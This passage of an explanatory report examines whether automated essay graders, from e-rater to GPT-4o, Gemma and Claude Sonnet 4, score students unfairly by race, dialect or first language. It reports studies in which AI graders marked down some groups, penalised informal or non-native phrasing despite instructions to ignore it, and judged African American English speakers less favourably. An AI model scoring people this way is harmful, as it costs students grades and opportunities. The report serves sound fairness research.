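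Burstein and Chodorow considered the differences small, noting that e-rater came within one point of the human score on about 92 per cent of essays, with no significant variation between language groups. But they also calculated that giving every essay a 4 would have come within one point on about 84 per cent. Agreement within one point is too coarse to reveal a gap of a third of a point.

They also concluded that non-standard grammar had not interfered with the program's analysis. This version of e-rater used sentence structures, linking phrases and topic vocabulary, but not yet the error rates that version 2 relied on, so the result may not hold for later versions.

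### Two studies that found small gaps

In 2006, most essays on the GMAT, an admissions test for business schools, got one score from a human rater and one from the scoring program IntelliMetric. A British test taker wrote to ask whether the program marked down essays that weren't in American English. *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT® AWA* (Guo, 2009) investigated this question and made five other comparisons, using the records of 104,332 people who took the test in 2006.

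Guo drew a random sample of 300 people from each group and used a statistical procedure to match each person with a similar one from a comparison group, based on characteristics such as human essay score, other test scores, university grades and age. If the program was fair, the matched groups should have had about the same machine scores. The table shows how far each group scored above or below its comparison group, in points on a scale from 0 to 6. The last column subtracts the small difference in human scores that remained after matching.

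| Comparison | Human difference | IntelliMetric difference | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other native English speakers and US English speakers | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Second-language speakers and native speakers | +0.09 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Women and men | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| African American and white test takers | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

None of the differences in IntelliMetric's scores was statistically significant. Guo also reported no unfair treatment of Asian American or Latino test takers.

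The study makes a large bias in the GMAT scores unlikely, but it had limited power to find a small one. Guo chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.2 points, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 0.1. Guo also left out the essays on which the program and the human disagreed most, those with ratings more than one point apart, because a third rating from a human had changed their scores.

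The second-language group combined speakers of all first languages. If IntelliMetric had raised Chinese speakers' scores and lowered Spanish speakers', as e-rater did in 1999, much of the effect would have cancelled out.

Klein (2008), in *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students’ answers*, found that machine scoring slightly narrowed racial gaps. Of the 1,359 students in the study, from 14 colleges, ETS programs scored GRE essays by 590 and a longer memo about a skating accident by 323. Klein put white and Asian students in one group and everyone else in another. On the GRE essays, with scores converted to the SAT scale, the first group led by 122 points with human scoring and 105 with machine scoring. On the memo, it led by 2.61 points with human scoring and 2.19 with machine scoring. Both changes are about a tenth of a standard deviation. Men and women had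 similar averages under either method.

Some of that narrowing may have come from imprecise machine scoring, which brings group averages closer together. On one type of GRE essay, scores from two human readers correlated at .84, and human and machine scores at .73. On the other type, the correlations were .86 and .67.

Klein's grouping could also hide opposite effects on, for example, African American and Hispanic students. Klein paid the students to take part in a research study, so they had little reason to prepare for machine scoring as GRE candidates might.

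### Writers from China and African American writers on the GRE

In a 2012 article, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali of ETS compared human and e-rater scores on the two essay tasks then in the GRE. Writers took a position on a general statement in the issue essay and criticised someone else's reasoning in the argument essay. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises the article and related ETS studies.

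Bridgeman and colleagues sampled about 3,000 issue essays and 3,000 argument essays. For most groups, e-rater and the human raters gave nearly the same average score. On the issue essay, e-rater's scores correlated more highly with a human rater's than two human raters' scores did with each other, and this was true in every American gender and ethnic group.

Writers from mainland China were the main exception. Their issue essays averaged 3.29 from human raters and 3.74 from e-rater. E-rater also scored their argument essays higher than human raters did, but the gap was smaller. African American writers averaged 3.3 from human raters on the argument essay and 3.1 from e-rater.

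Chaitanya Ramineni, David Williamson and Vincent Weng, also at ETS, found a similar pattern in essays from 2009 and 2010. These are their results for the issue essay. A positive SMD means that e-rater scored the group higher than human raters did.

| Group | Number | Human average | E-rater average | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested in mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| Tested in India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
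| Tested in Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Tested in Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |

The gap for writers from China was again 0.45 points. Human raters gave writers from India, Korea and Taiwan similarly low average scores, but e-rater scored those groups almost the same as the humans did. The tendency of an inexact program to raise a low-scoring group's scores therefore doesn't fully explain the higher scores for writers from China.

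On the argument essay, human raters gave African American writers a slightly higher average score than writers from China, but e-rater gave African American writers the lower average. A graduate school that compared applicants by e-rater's scores alone would have ranked the two groups in the opposite order from the human raters.

These group differences did not show up in the figures for all writers together. In a third ETS evaluation that Wendler and Bridgeman include, the overall SMD averaged 0.01 on the issue essay and 0.02 on the argument essay. Yet differences for particular groups were as large as 0.60 in favour of writers from China on the issue essay, and 0.18 against African American writers on the argument essay.

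### Why e-rater and human raters disagreed

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that writers from China scored highly because they used memorised text, and suggested that coaching schools there encouraged students to learn long passages of generic, correct English. ETS trains human raters to lower the score of off-topic writing, but e-rater could not recognise it as well. Two comparisons support this explanation. E-rater did not raise the scores of writers from Taiwan, who share a language with those from mainland China. The gap between e-rater and human scores was also smaller on the argument essay, where a generic passage is harder to fit in.

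This evidence is indirect, because neither comparison identifies memorised passages in the essays. A 2012 study of the TOEFL also complicates it. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, the study found that e-rater tended to inflate scores for students from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as China. Either students in all four places had memorised passages for that test, or something else about their essays raised the machine scores.

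Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for causes of the differences in how humans and e‐rater reach a score. In an earlier version of this work, five expert raters rescored 90 issue essays by writers from China and 313 argument essays by writers from China and Taiwan and by African American writers. The researchers chose these essays because their human and machine scores were furthest apart.

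That selection probably explains why press accounts of the 2018 report give much larger gaps, of 1.3 points in favour of writers from China and 0.81 points against African Americans. Those figures cannot be averages for everyone in these groups, because the average gap was 0.45 points for writers from China on the issue essay and about 0.2 points for African American writers on the argument essay. The press figures most likely describe the essays chosen for their extreme disagreement.

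The experts' review suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, gave too much credit for length and occasionally gave too little for content. The program's own measurements were consistent with this. Compared with all test takers, writers from China wrote longer issue essays with more errors, and e-rater rated their organization and vocabulary higher.

E-rater adds up its weighted features (linear weighting), so length and rare words can make up for poor grammar. Ramineni and Williamson found that human raters seemed to follow conditional rules instead. A rater might decide that an essay without a relevant argument cannot get more than a 3, however long it is. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) describe human rating as a recursive process in which raters interpret the text and judge it against criteria, their expectations and other texts.

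An invented example with two writers shows how these methods can differ. The first writer surrounds a thin argument with long memorised paragraphs and makes many errors in the other sentences. The second writes a short, clear argument in dialect grammar that the program counts as errors. The program starts from 3.5 and adds or subtracts points for each standard deviation above or below the average essay.

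| Feature | Points per standard deviation | Memorised essay | Points | Short dialect essay | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and organization | 0.6 | +1.5 | +0.90 | −1.0 | −0.60 |
| Rare words | 0.3 | +1.0 | +0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Freedom from errors | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.40 | −1.0 | −0.40 |
| **Machine score** | | | **4.30** | | **2.35** |

Suppose a human rater gives at most a 3 to an essay with little relevant argument, and at least a 3 to an essay with a clear argument if its errors do not obscure the meaning. The rater scores one essay of each kind and gives both a 3. The program counts the same rate of errors in each, but its rounded scores are 4 for the first essay and 2 for the second.

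The real evidence is much better for the first essay than for the second. ETS's summary describes the features of the Chinese essays but not those of the African American ones, so dialect is only a possible cause of the lower scores. The experts thought e-rater's scoring was too lenient on errors, which suggests that dialect isn't the whole explanation. If human raters generally deducted more for errors than e-rater did, essays with more apparent errors should have scored relatively well with e-rater. Much of the gap would then have to come from shorter essays, or from good content that e-rater missed.

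### ETS's response

ETS's main reply is that these differences did not affect students' GRE scores. It used e-rater only to check human scores, so every reported score came from human raters. If the first human score and the machine score were more than half a point apart, a second human read the essay. ETS chose that limit because it left no group with a difference large enough to cause concern. Ramineni and Williamson also concluded that using e-rater only as a check had prevented harm to examinees' scores.

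The reply is reasonable for the GRE but does not cover tests on which the machine score counts toward the result. *Evaluation of the "e-rater"® Scoring Engine for the "TOEFL"® Independent and Integrated Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended that e-rater contribute to the TOEFL result. The machine score could differ from the human score by up to 1.5 points on one task and 1.0 on the other. A machine score half a point too high would usually fall within those limits and, if the two scores had equal weight, would raise the result by a quarter of a point.

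Counting the machine score can make results slightly more consistent overall. Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice, and compared scores from different methods at one sitting with the human scores from the other. One human rater plus e-rater came within half a point of those human scores 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for two human raters and 75.5 per cent for check scoring. These figures are averages over everyone, so counting the machine score could still give one group an unfair advantage.

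Developers could also change the weights, but Bridgeman has argued that an adjustment that helps one group is likely to hurt another. In the invented example, doubling the penalty for errors would lower the memorised essay's score from 4.30 to 3.90, closer to the human score of 3. It would also lower the dialect essay's score from 2.35 to 1.95, further from the human score.

Halving the weight on length and organization would bring both essays' scores closer to the human score, to 3.85 and 2.65. Other students would lose points, including some whose long essays deserved high scores. If the original weights were the best predictors of human scores, the change would also make the program less accurate overall. That loss of accuracy may be small in practice. In *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, Attali (2007) found that giving all of e-rater's features equal weight significantly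 reduced the correlation between score and essay length, while the scores remained just as reliable.

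## Do language-model graders penalise dialect or race?

ETS could trace a group's low e-rater scores to the weight on errors or length, but developers cannot do this with language-model graders, so researchers have tested them in two other ways. Some compare machine and human scores by race on real essays, without telling the grader anything about the writers. Others keep an essay's content the same but change its dialect or how the grading instructions describe the student.

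Tests for a dialect penalty and comparisons of scores by race measure different things. Many Black students write their essays in standard English, so a grader could penalise African American English heavily and still show only a small gap in average scores between Black and white students. A grader could also score Black students lower for reasons unrelated to dialect, such as essay length.

Tests so far have found only small gaps between Black and white students. The best-known result for a general language model concerns Asian American students. Very few experiments have directly tested dialect in essays.

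### Fine-tuned models

Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, tested XLNet, a model from the same generation as BERT that can read longer texts. They used PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, which records each writer's race. They fine-tuned XLNet on about 12,400 essays and used it to score 10,356 others. Its QWK with the final human scores was 0.86, compared with 0.745 between two human raters, and its overall SMD was −0.01.

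The researchers then weighted the essays so that the groups they compared had the same human scores. After this adjustment, Black students' machine scores were 0.07 standard deviations below white students', a statistically significant difference. Hispanic students scored 0.06 below white students and Asian students 0.07 above them, but neither difference was significant. On individual essay questions, the gap between Black and white students ranged from 0.03 in favour of Black students to 0.29 against them.

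If a standard deviation is about one point, a gap of 0.07 standard deviations would result from one Black student in fourteen losing a full point. Kwako and Ormerod call the effect small but note that a small difference on a high-school exit exam could stop some students from graduating.

Some or all of this gap may be a false one created by matching groups on human scores. If the final PERSUADE score combines two raters who agree at 0.745, its reliability is about 0.85, which leaves an unreliable share of 0.15. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, give average human scores of 3.10 for white students and 2.58 for Black students on part of the collection, about half a standard deviation apart. A perfectly fair program would then have appeared to mark Black students down by about 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.07 standard deviations,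 which is the gap that Kwako and Ormerod found. This estimate is rough, but it makes their result weak evidence of bias in XLNet.

Badola and colleagues compared average scores without matching. They fine-tuned a small version of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on 10,875 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 2,000 more.

| Group | Essays | Human average | SMD | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 894 | 3.09 | +0.15 | 0.84 |
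| Hispanic | 537 | 2.85 | +0.17 | 0.81 |
| Black | 366 | 2.69 | +0.15 | 0.81 |
| Asian | 98 | 3.20 | +0.16 | 0.81 |
| Other | 106 | 2.92 | +0.18 | 0.81 |

Every group's standardized mean difference (SMD) exceeds the usual limit of 0.10, but the program overscored all of them by about the same amount. Without matching, the gap between Black and white students almost disappears. An inexact program tends to raise a low-scoring group's scores, which could still mask a small penalty in this comparison.

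Essays give a model only weak clues to the writer's race. When Badola and colleagues trained DeBERTa to identify it, the model was right about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for always answering "white". They also showed GPT-4o five essays by students from one group and asked it to name the group and then write similar essays. GPT-4o had named the right group for about a third of the essays it produced, compared with a fifth for random guessing among the five groups. A grader can still be biased without identifying a student's race if it marks down something that one group writes more often.

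### GPT-4o and Asian American students

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 essays from PERSUADE. They gave the model the same 1-to-6 rubric the human raters used, but no sample essays. The Hechinger Report described the results from the researchers' unpublished draft.

GPT-4o gave an average score of 2.8, while the human raters gave 3.7. Its average was about 0.9 points below the human one for white, Black and Hispanic students, and about 1.1 points below for Asian American students (3.2 instead of 4.3). Most of the difference therefore arose because GPT-4o scored every group lower, but Asian American students lost about 0.2 points more than the others. Johnson and Zhang thought this gap was not terribly large but too substantial to ignore, and wrote that it "doesn't seem fair". They did not know its cause.

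One possible cause is that GPT-4o almost never gave the top score. It awarded three sixes, while human raters awarded 732. Asian American students had the highest human average in the collection, so a larger share of their essays probably earned a 6 from human raters. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 per cent of Asian American students' essays and 5 per cent of other students' essays earned a 6 from human raters, and that GPT-4o deducted one point more from these essays than from the rest. The additional sixes would lower the Asian American average by an extra 0.1 points, about half of the gap.

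GPT-4o may also have narrowed the whole range of scores. Suppose it kept two-thirds of the distance between each human score and the minimum score of 1. The human average for all students, 3.7, would become 1 + ⅔ × 2.7 = 2.8, and the human average for Asian American students, 4.3, would become 1 + ⅔ × 3.3 = 3.2. Both results match the averages GPT-4o gave, so a rule that ignores race can reproduce the extra deduction for Asian American students.

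The same rule would take fewer points from groups with lower human averages, but the reported figures fit that prediction less well. According to a reader who commented on the article, GPT-4o's average was 73 per cent of the human average for Black and Hispanic students, 75 per cent for Asian students and 77 per cent for white students. At those percentages, a loss of 0.9 points implies human averages of about 3.3 for Black and Hispanic students and 3.9 for white students.

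| Group | Human average | Loss under the two-thirds rule | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| White | about 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Black and Hispanic | about 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

By this comparison, Black and Hispanic students lost slightly more than the rule predicts and white students slightly less. Differences of 0.1 could come from rounding, so they do not establish a bias against Black or Hispanic students. The group that appears worst off depends on the measure. Asian American students lost the most points, while Black and Hispanic students lost the largest share of their human scores. That share is a poor measure because the scale starts at 1, so no essay can lose its last point.

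According to The Hechinger Report, a BERT-based program from a 2021 coding competition produced the opposite result for Asian American students, scoring their answers on a reading test higher than human raters did.

### The Learning Agency's test

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, tested GPT-4o on about 5,200 unpublished essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. Most of the team worked at the Learning Agency, an education organisation that helped create the collection. Their grading instructions gave more help than Johnson and Zhang's, including a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that human raters had given that score.

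GPT-4o gave more 3s and 4s than the human raters and no 6s. The lack of 6s matters less here than in the ETS test, because the model's instructions included the fact that only 0.61 per cent of essays had earned one. At that rate, the whole test would contain about 30.

The largest racial difference was between Asian and Black students, whose machine scores were 0.71 standard deviations apart. This figure compares only machine scores, so it does not show whether GPT-4o treated either group differently from a human rater. The human raters also scored Asian students higher than Black students. The difference in human scores was about 0.6 standard deviations on the PERSUADE essays that Badola and colleagues used for training. GPT-4o's narrower range of scores could account for the rest, since it makes the same gap in points a larger number of standard deviations.

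Burleigh and colleagues also compared GPT-4o's average score with the human average within each group. The differences were small or negligible for every group and not statistically significant for Asian students. The extra deduction that Johnson and Zhang found did not appear. The sample essays and percentages may have corrected GPT-4o's severity, but the two studies also used different essays, so it is unclear which change mattered.

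Both tests used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and there is much less evidence about race for newer models. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, included the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but compared students only by whether they were English learners. They note that few studies of general language models have compared groups of students, and most of those concern multilingual learners. DeBERTa, the model in the 2026 ETS study, is older than GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o itself gave different results with different instructions and essays, none of these figures is a safe estimate for a current model.

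### Telling the grader a student's race

A teacher who asks a chatbot to mark an essay may also describe the student, perhaps to get feedback at the right level. Researchers can test the effect by submitting the same essay several times and changing only the description.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of the risks of language models in education, describes an experiment by Warr. ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples differently depending on how an eighth-grade student's race, social and economic background, and type of school were described.

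*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) reports a smaller demonstration in which a third-grade essay got a higher score when the instructions called the student "White" than when they called the student "Black". The instructions were otherwise identical. One essay is not enough to estimate an average effect, particularly because a chatbot may give the same essay different scores on different attempts.

The direction of the effect is also inconsistent. Burleigh and colleagues mention a study in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to students described as Black or white than to students described as Hispanic or whose race was not mentioned.

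*Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a much larger experiment at Stanford University, examined written feedback rather than scores. The researchers asked four language models to comment on 600 essays by middle-school students, then submitted each essay 12 more times with added information about the student's race, gender, motivation or learning disability. All four models gave more praise to essays attributed to Black students, according to *Study Finds AI Models Are Less Likely to Give Constructive Criticism* in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that the researchers also found "feedback withholding bias", in which some groups received less criticism. Students who get praise instead of correction may learn less, and a test of scores alone would not detect this harm.

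A student's name may have a similar effect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) cites audits in which a person's name affected a language model's advice or its ranking of job applicants, but those audits did not test essay scores. Schools can avoid both problems by leaving names and personal details out of the grading instructions, but they cannot remove a student's dialect without rewriting the essay.

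### Dialect and human raters

African American English follows its own grammatical rules. For example, "she busy" means she is busy now, while "she be busy" means she is usually busy. A reader who knows only standard English may take both for mistakes.

An experiment with human raters provides a baseline. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, used a one-hour writing exam that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass. They corrected the surface errors in three old exam essays, one weak, one middling and one strong, and then made several versions of each. One version contained eight features typical of African American English, and another contained eight ordinary errors by standard English writers, such as misspellings. The exam's administrator mixed these essays in with real ones, so the raters did not know they were part of a study.

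The odds of failing were 6.1 times higher for the dialect version of the middling essay than for the version with standard English errors. For the strong essay, they were 9.1 times higher. If 20 per cent of raters had failed the standard English version of the middling essay, about 60 per cent would have failed the dialect version. Some of this penalty may reflect the choice of errors, since a rater may object less to a comma splice than to a non-standard verb. The effect is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the full set of versions produced only 358 ratings.

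A language model fine-tuned on scores like these could learn the same penalty.

### Dialect in mathematics answers

Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, tested GPT-4o in 2025 on real answers from ASSISTments, an online platform for school mathematics. They collected 394 answers with at least one of four dialect features:

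- more than one negative in a sentence ("We didn't get no cards")
- a verb form that does not change with the subject ("They is not the same")
- "done" in place of "did" ("He done more than Andre")
- "be" for something habitual ("They be on the TV all night")

The answers came from 75 schools, mostly in the American South, and the researchers chose schools with many Black students. One researcher, who had specialist training, then rewrote the chosen feature of each answer in standard English and left the rest unchanged. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4.

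The original answers averaged 1.36 and the rewritten ones 1.39. The reported difference was −0.02 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.09, so the study found no effect of changing one feature. The interval is about as wide as it would be if different students had written the two sets of answers. A test that made full use of the pairs might have detected a smaller effect.

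The result is also limited because many of the rewritten answers still contained other dialect features and misspellings, so the experiment did not compare dialect with fully standard English. At least one change altered the mathematics. A student had written that "no one can't pay no more than" 12 dollars, and the new version stated that anyone could pay more.

Siedahmed and colleagues then used grading instructions that described the four dialect features and told GPT-4o not to penalise them. Scores rose by 0.34 points for the original answers and by 0.26 for the rewritten ones. The researchers attribute part of the increase to dialect, but the new instructions also relaxed the rubric. The first set required a "complete explanation or justification" for a 4, while the second required only complete and correct work. This could explain why both versions gained. The extra 0.08 points for the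 original answers might be an effect of dialect, but the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance.

### Dialect in essays

These results may not apply to essays, because a mathematics grader can check whether an answer is right regardless of its grammar. An experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is a reason for caution. They wrote 20 answers in each of three subjects, then produced versions with grammar errors, informal wording or non-native phrasing. They told two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to score only the content from 1 to 10 and to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

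| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama | Points lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Informal wording | 1.90 | 1.20 |

All four losses were statistically significant. The same changes had little effect on mathematics and programming scores. Telling a model to ignore style therefore did not stop style from affecting its essay scores.

The informal style the researchers tested, with spellings such as "u" and phrases such as "and boom", is not African American English. Rewriting an argument as casual conversation may also make it less precise, whereas replacing "they are" with "they is" does not. The experiment shows that wording can affect these models' essay scores, but it does not measure the effect of dialect.

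The closest evidence comes from 2025 experiments by Jaclyn Ocumpaugh, who also worked on the mathematics study, and two colleagues. They added or removed features of African American English in essays and had GPT-4 score the results. Siedahmed and colleagues describe the findings in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, GPT-4 was slightly less biased than human raters and, at settings that made its answers less random, scored bad essays below good essays containing dialect. In another, it reacted more strongly to dialect than to bad writing. Both descriptions include some bias against dialect. Describing the dialect features to GPT-4 and telling it to treat the essays as written in the student's own voice reduced the bias but did not remove it.

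Direct evidence on dialect in essays is limited. It is enough to suspect that some language-model graders penalise African American English, but not enough to say how many points a typical student would lose or whether current models do the same.

### Dialect bias outside grading

Research on other tasks gives stronger reasons to suspect a penalty. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models judged people less favourably when their words appeared in African American English rather than standard English, even though the text never stated the speaker's race.

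*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used a task closer to grading, in which models rated the writers of tweets from one to five on personal traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave the writers of tweets in African American English lower scores for positive traits and higher scores for negative ones. A grader that forms a poor impression of a writer might also give the essay a lower score, but these experiments did not test that. An essay grader also has a rubric and several paragraphs of argument, which is much more information than a tweet provides.

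*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that after a passage in African American English, all six models tested tended to favour a continuation in standard English over one in the same dialect. Grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. The models thus treat the dialect as less likely, but this would lower an essay's score only if a grader also treated unlikely wording as bad writing.

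The same paper cites evidence that artificial dialect text, made by converting standard English with rules or a language model, underestimates the effects of real dialect. An essay experiment using automatic conversion might therefore find too small a penalty. Starting from students' own writing, as Siedahmed and colleagues did, avoids that problem if the researchers convert the whole essay and check that its meaning has not changed.

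A scoring program can also check a student's ideas without judging the language. Kim, Passonneau and colleagues (2025), in *NLP-enabled automated assessment of scientific explanations*, tested PyrEval, a program that checks whether a science essay contains six expected ideas, such as the conservation of energy. On work by 307 eighth-grade students, it did not penalise non-standard features such as "the cart go down". This approach suits a science class, where grammar is not being assessed, but would not suit a writing test whose rubric gives credit for style and standard grammar.

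## Do language-model graders treat second-language writers fairly?

In the largest study, a fine-tuned language model scored German and French speakers higher than Japanese and Korean speakers whose essays human graders had put in the same score band. About half of that gap probably reflects differences in essay quality that the human scores were too coarse to show, rather than bias. Studies of American schoolchildren have found smaller and less consistent differences. The clearest evidence of unfair scoring comes from an experiment in which two models marked down essays for non-native phrasing even though researchers had told them to ignore it.

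### Eleven first languages on the TOEFL

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, John Gayed of Waseda University tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 that he had fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays. The 12,100 test essays came from a public collection, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The essays answered eight questions that were not in the training data. The model received the rubric, the question and the essay, but no information about the writer.

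The collection gives only a band for each essay's human score: low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4.0 to 5.0). When Gayed converted the model's scores to the same bands, they matched the human ones for 77.8 per cent of essays, with a QWK of 0.702. Agreement varied little between questions.

It varied more with first language. The offset in this table is how many standard deviations the model's scores for a group were above or below the average for essays that human raters placed in the same band.

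| First language | Offset | Essays in the high band | Essays in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2% | 26 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8% | 23 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4% | 13 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6% | 52 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8% | 9 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28.5% | 5 |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 31.5% | 7 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0% | 83 |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18.1% | 30 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1% | 50 |
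| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0% | 56 |

Within every band, speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Spanish and Italian) scored higher than speakers of the three East Asian ones. The gap was 0.21 points in the low band and about 0.3 points in the medium and high bands. For Chinese speakers, this is the reverse of e-rater's pattern on the GRE, where the program scored writers from mainland China higher than human raters did.

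The offset affects strong and weak writers differently. Among essays that human raters placed in the high band, the model gave the same band to 85.6 per cent of those by German speakers but only 51.6 per cent of those by Japanese speakers. Among essays that human raters placed in the low band, the model gave a higher band to 52 per cent of those by speakers of European languages, compared with 34 per cent of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

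Differences in the number of training essays per language don't explain the pattern. Chinese speakers contributed the most training essays but did not do best. Korean and Spanish speakers contributed almost the same number, yet their offsets have opposite signs. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43, which was not statistically significant. However, this test doesn't account for the scores those essays received. If most of the Korean speakers' training essays had low scores, the model could have learned to associate their style with weak writing.

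### Real differences within the score bands

Gayed offers two explanations for the offsets and says the data cannot fully separate them. The model may respond to stylistic features that come from the writer's first language, which the rubric does not measure. Or the essays may really differ in quality within a band, since an essay that barely reaches the medium band gets the same label as one that just misses the high band.

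The second explanation is plausible because the groups' overall results differ so much. Most German speakers' essays are in the high band, so their medium essays are probably near the top of the medium band. Japanese speakers' medium essays are more likely to be in the middle of it. Random error in the human scores adds to this effect. Among writers with the same human score, it creates a false gap in favour of the higher-scoring group.

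If this were the whole explanation, a group's offset should depend on how well the group did overall. It largely does, as the offsets in the table correlate at 0.94 with the share of essays in the high band. This pattern also fits two groups that a division between European and East Asian languages doesn't explain. Hindi speakers did well overall and had a large positive offset, while Italian speakers did less well and had an offset near zero.

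The size of the gap is harder to explain. The last column gives a rough estimate of the gap a perfectly accurate grader would show. The estimate assumes that each group's true scores follow a bell curve that fits its shares of low, medium and high essays, and that the human scores have a reliability of 0.8.

| Human band | Measured gap, European over East Asian languages | Gap expected from an accurate grader |
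|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.21 |

On these assumptions, an accurate grader would produce about half of the measured gap. If the reliability were 0.7, the expected gaps would rise to 0.12, 0.20 and 0.25, still below the measured gaps.

First language also seems to have some effect apart from overall results. French and Spanish speakers had almost the same share of essays in the high band and similar shares in the low band, but their offsets differed by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point. With 1,100 essays per language, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Korean speakers did better overall than Arabic speakers but had a lower offset.

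The gap looks much smaller without matching writers by band. Gayed's accuracy figures imply that the model raised German speakers' average by at most 0.06 of a band and lowered Japanese speakers' average by at most the same amount. These maximum shifts are SMDs of about 0.09, just inside the usual limit of 0.10. But imprecision could hide a real bias in this comparison by lowering a strong group's average.

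An earlier study that Gayed describes points to some real favouring of German speakers. Liu, Qi and Lu fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and compared its scores with human scores for 880 essays, without matching by band. The model was more lenient than the human raters towards all four language groups, and most lenient towards German speakers, with an SMD of +0.29. Imprecision would have lowered the scores of such a strong group. Both studies used the same collection of essays, so the result does not provide independent confirmation from new writers.

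Exact human scores for the 12,100 essays, or a second human rating of a sample, would show how much of the offset is bias. Without either, the study supports a modest effect of first language, but not one as large as the full gap of 0.2 to 0.3 points.

### English learners in American schools

American schools classify students as English learners while they are still acquiring English. Huang and Wilson compared how several graders scored English learners and their classmates on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. The human raters scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as ideas, organization and conventions, for a total between 6 and 30.

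One grader was PEG, a commercial program descended from Ellis Page's 1960s project. It now combines more than 800 text features with neural networks. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each given the full rubric and five scored sample essays. The last column shows the share of the variation in each grader's errors that English-learner status explained after the researchers controlled for the human score.

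| Grader | QWK, English learners | QWK, other students | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.6% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 1.6% |

All four graders agreed less closely with human raters on English learners' essays than on other students' essays, and the difference was largest for PEG. PEG's errors were also about 0.7 points larger for English learners on the 6-to-30 scale, while the size of the language models' errors did not differ significantly between the two groups.

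The last column seems to reverse this result, because the effect was significant for the language models but not for PEG. Huang and Wilson conclude that the language models had less obvious bias but that subtler inequities remained. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because PEG's 0.6 per cent is close to Gemini's 0.9 per cent, even though only Gemini's was significant. The comparison also matches students on an imperfect human score, which can create a small false gap.

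These figures can't be used to tell whether English learners received scores that were too high or too low, because neither the size of the errors nor the share of variation explained indicates the direction of the errors. A grader that is merely less accurate for English learners is still a problem, since more of them will get a wrong score, but consistently marking them down is a different problem.

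Burleigh and colleagues found little sign of an added penalty for English learners in their larger test of GPT-4o, which used essays by older students. GPT-4o scored English learners an average of 0.34 standard deviations below other students, and the researchers report a similar pattern in the human scores. GPT-4o therefore probably did not add a large bias of its own on those essays, but it could have shared one with the human raters.

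### Recognising non-native writers

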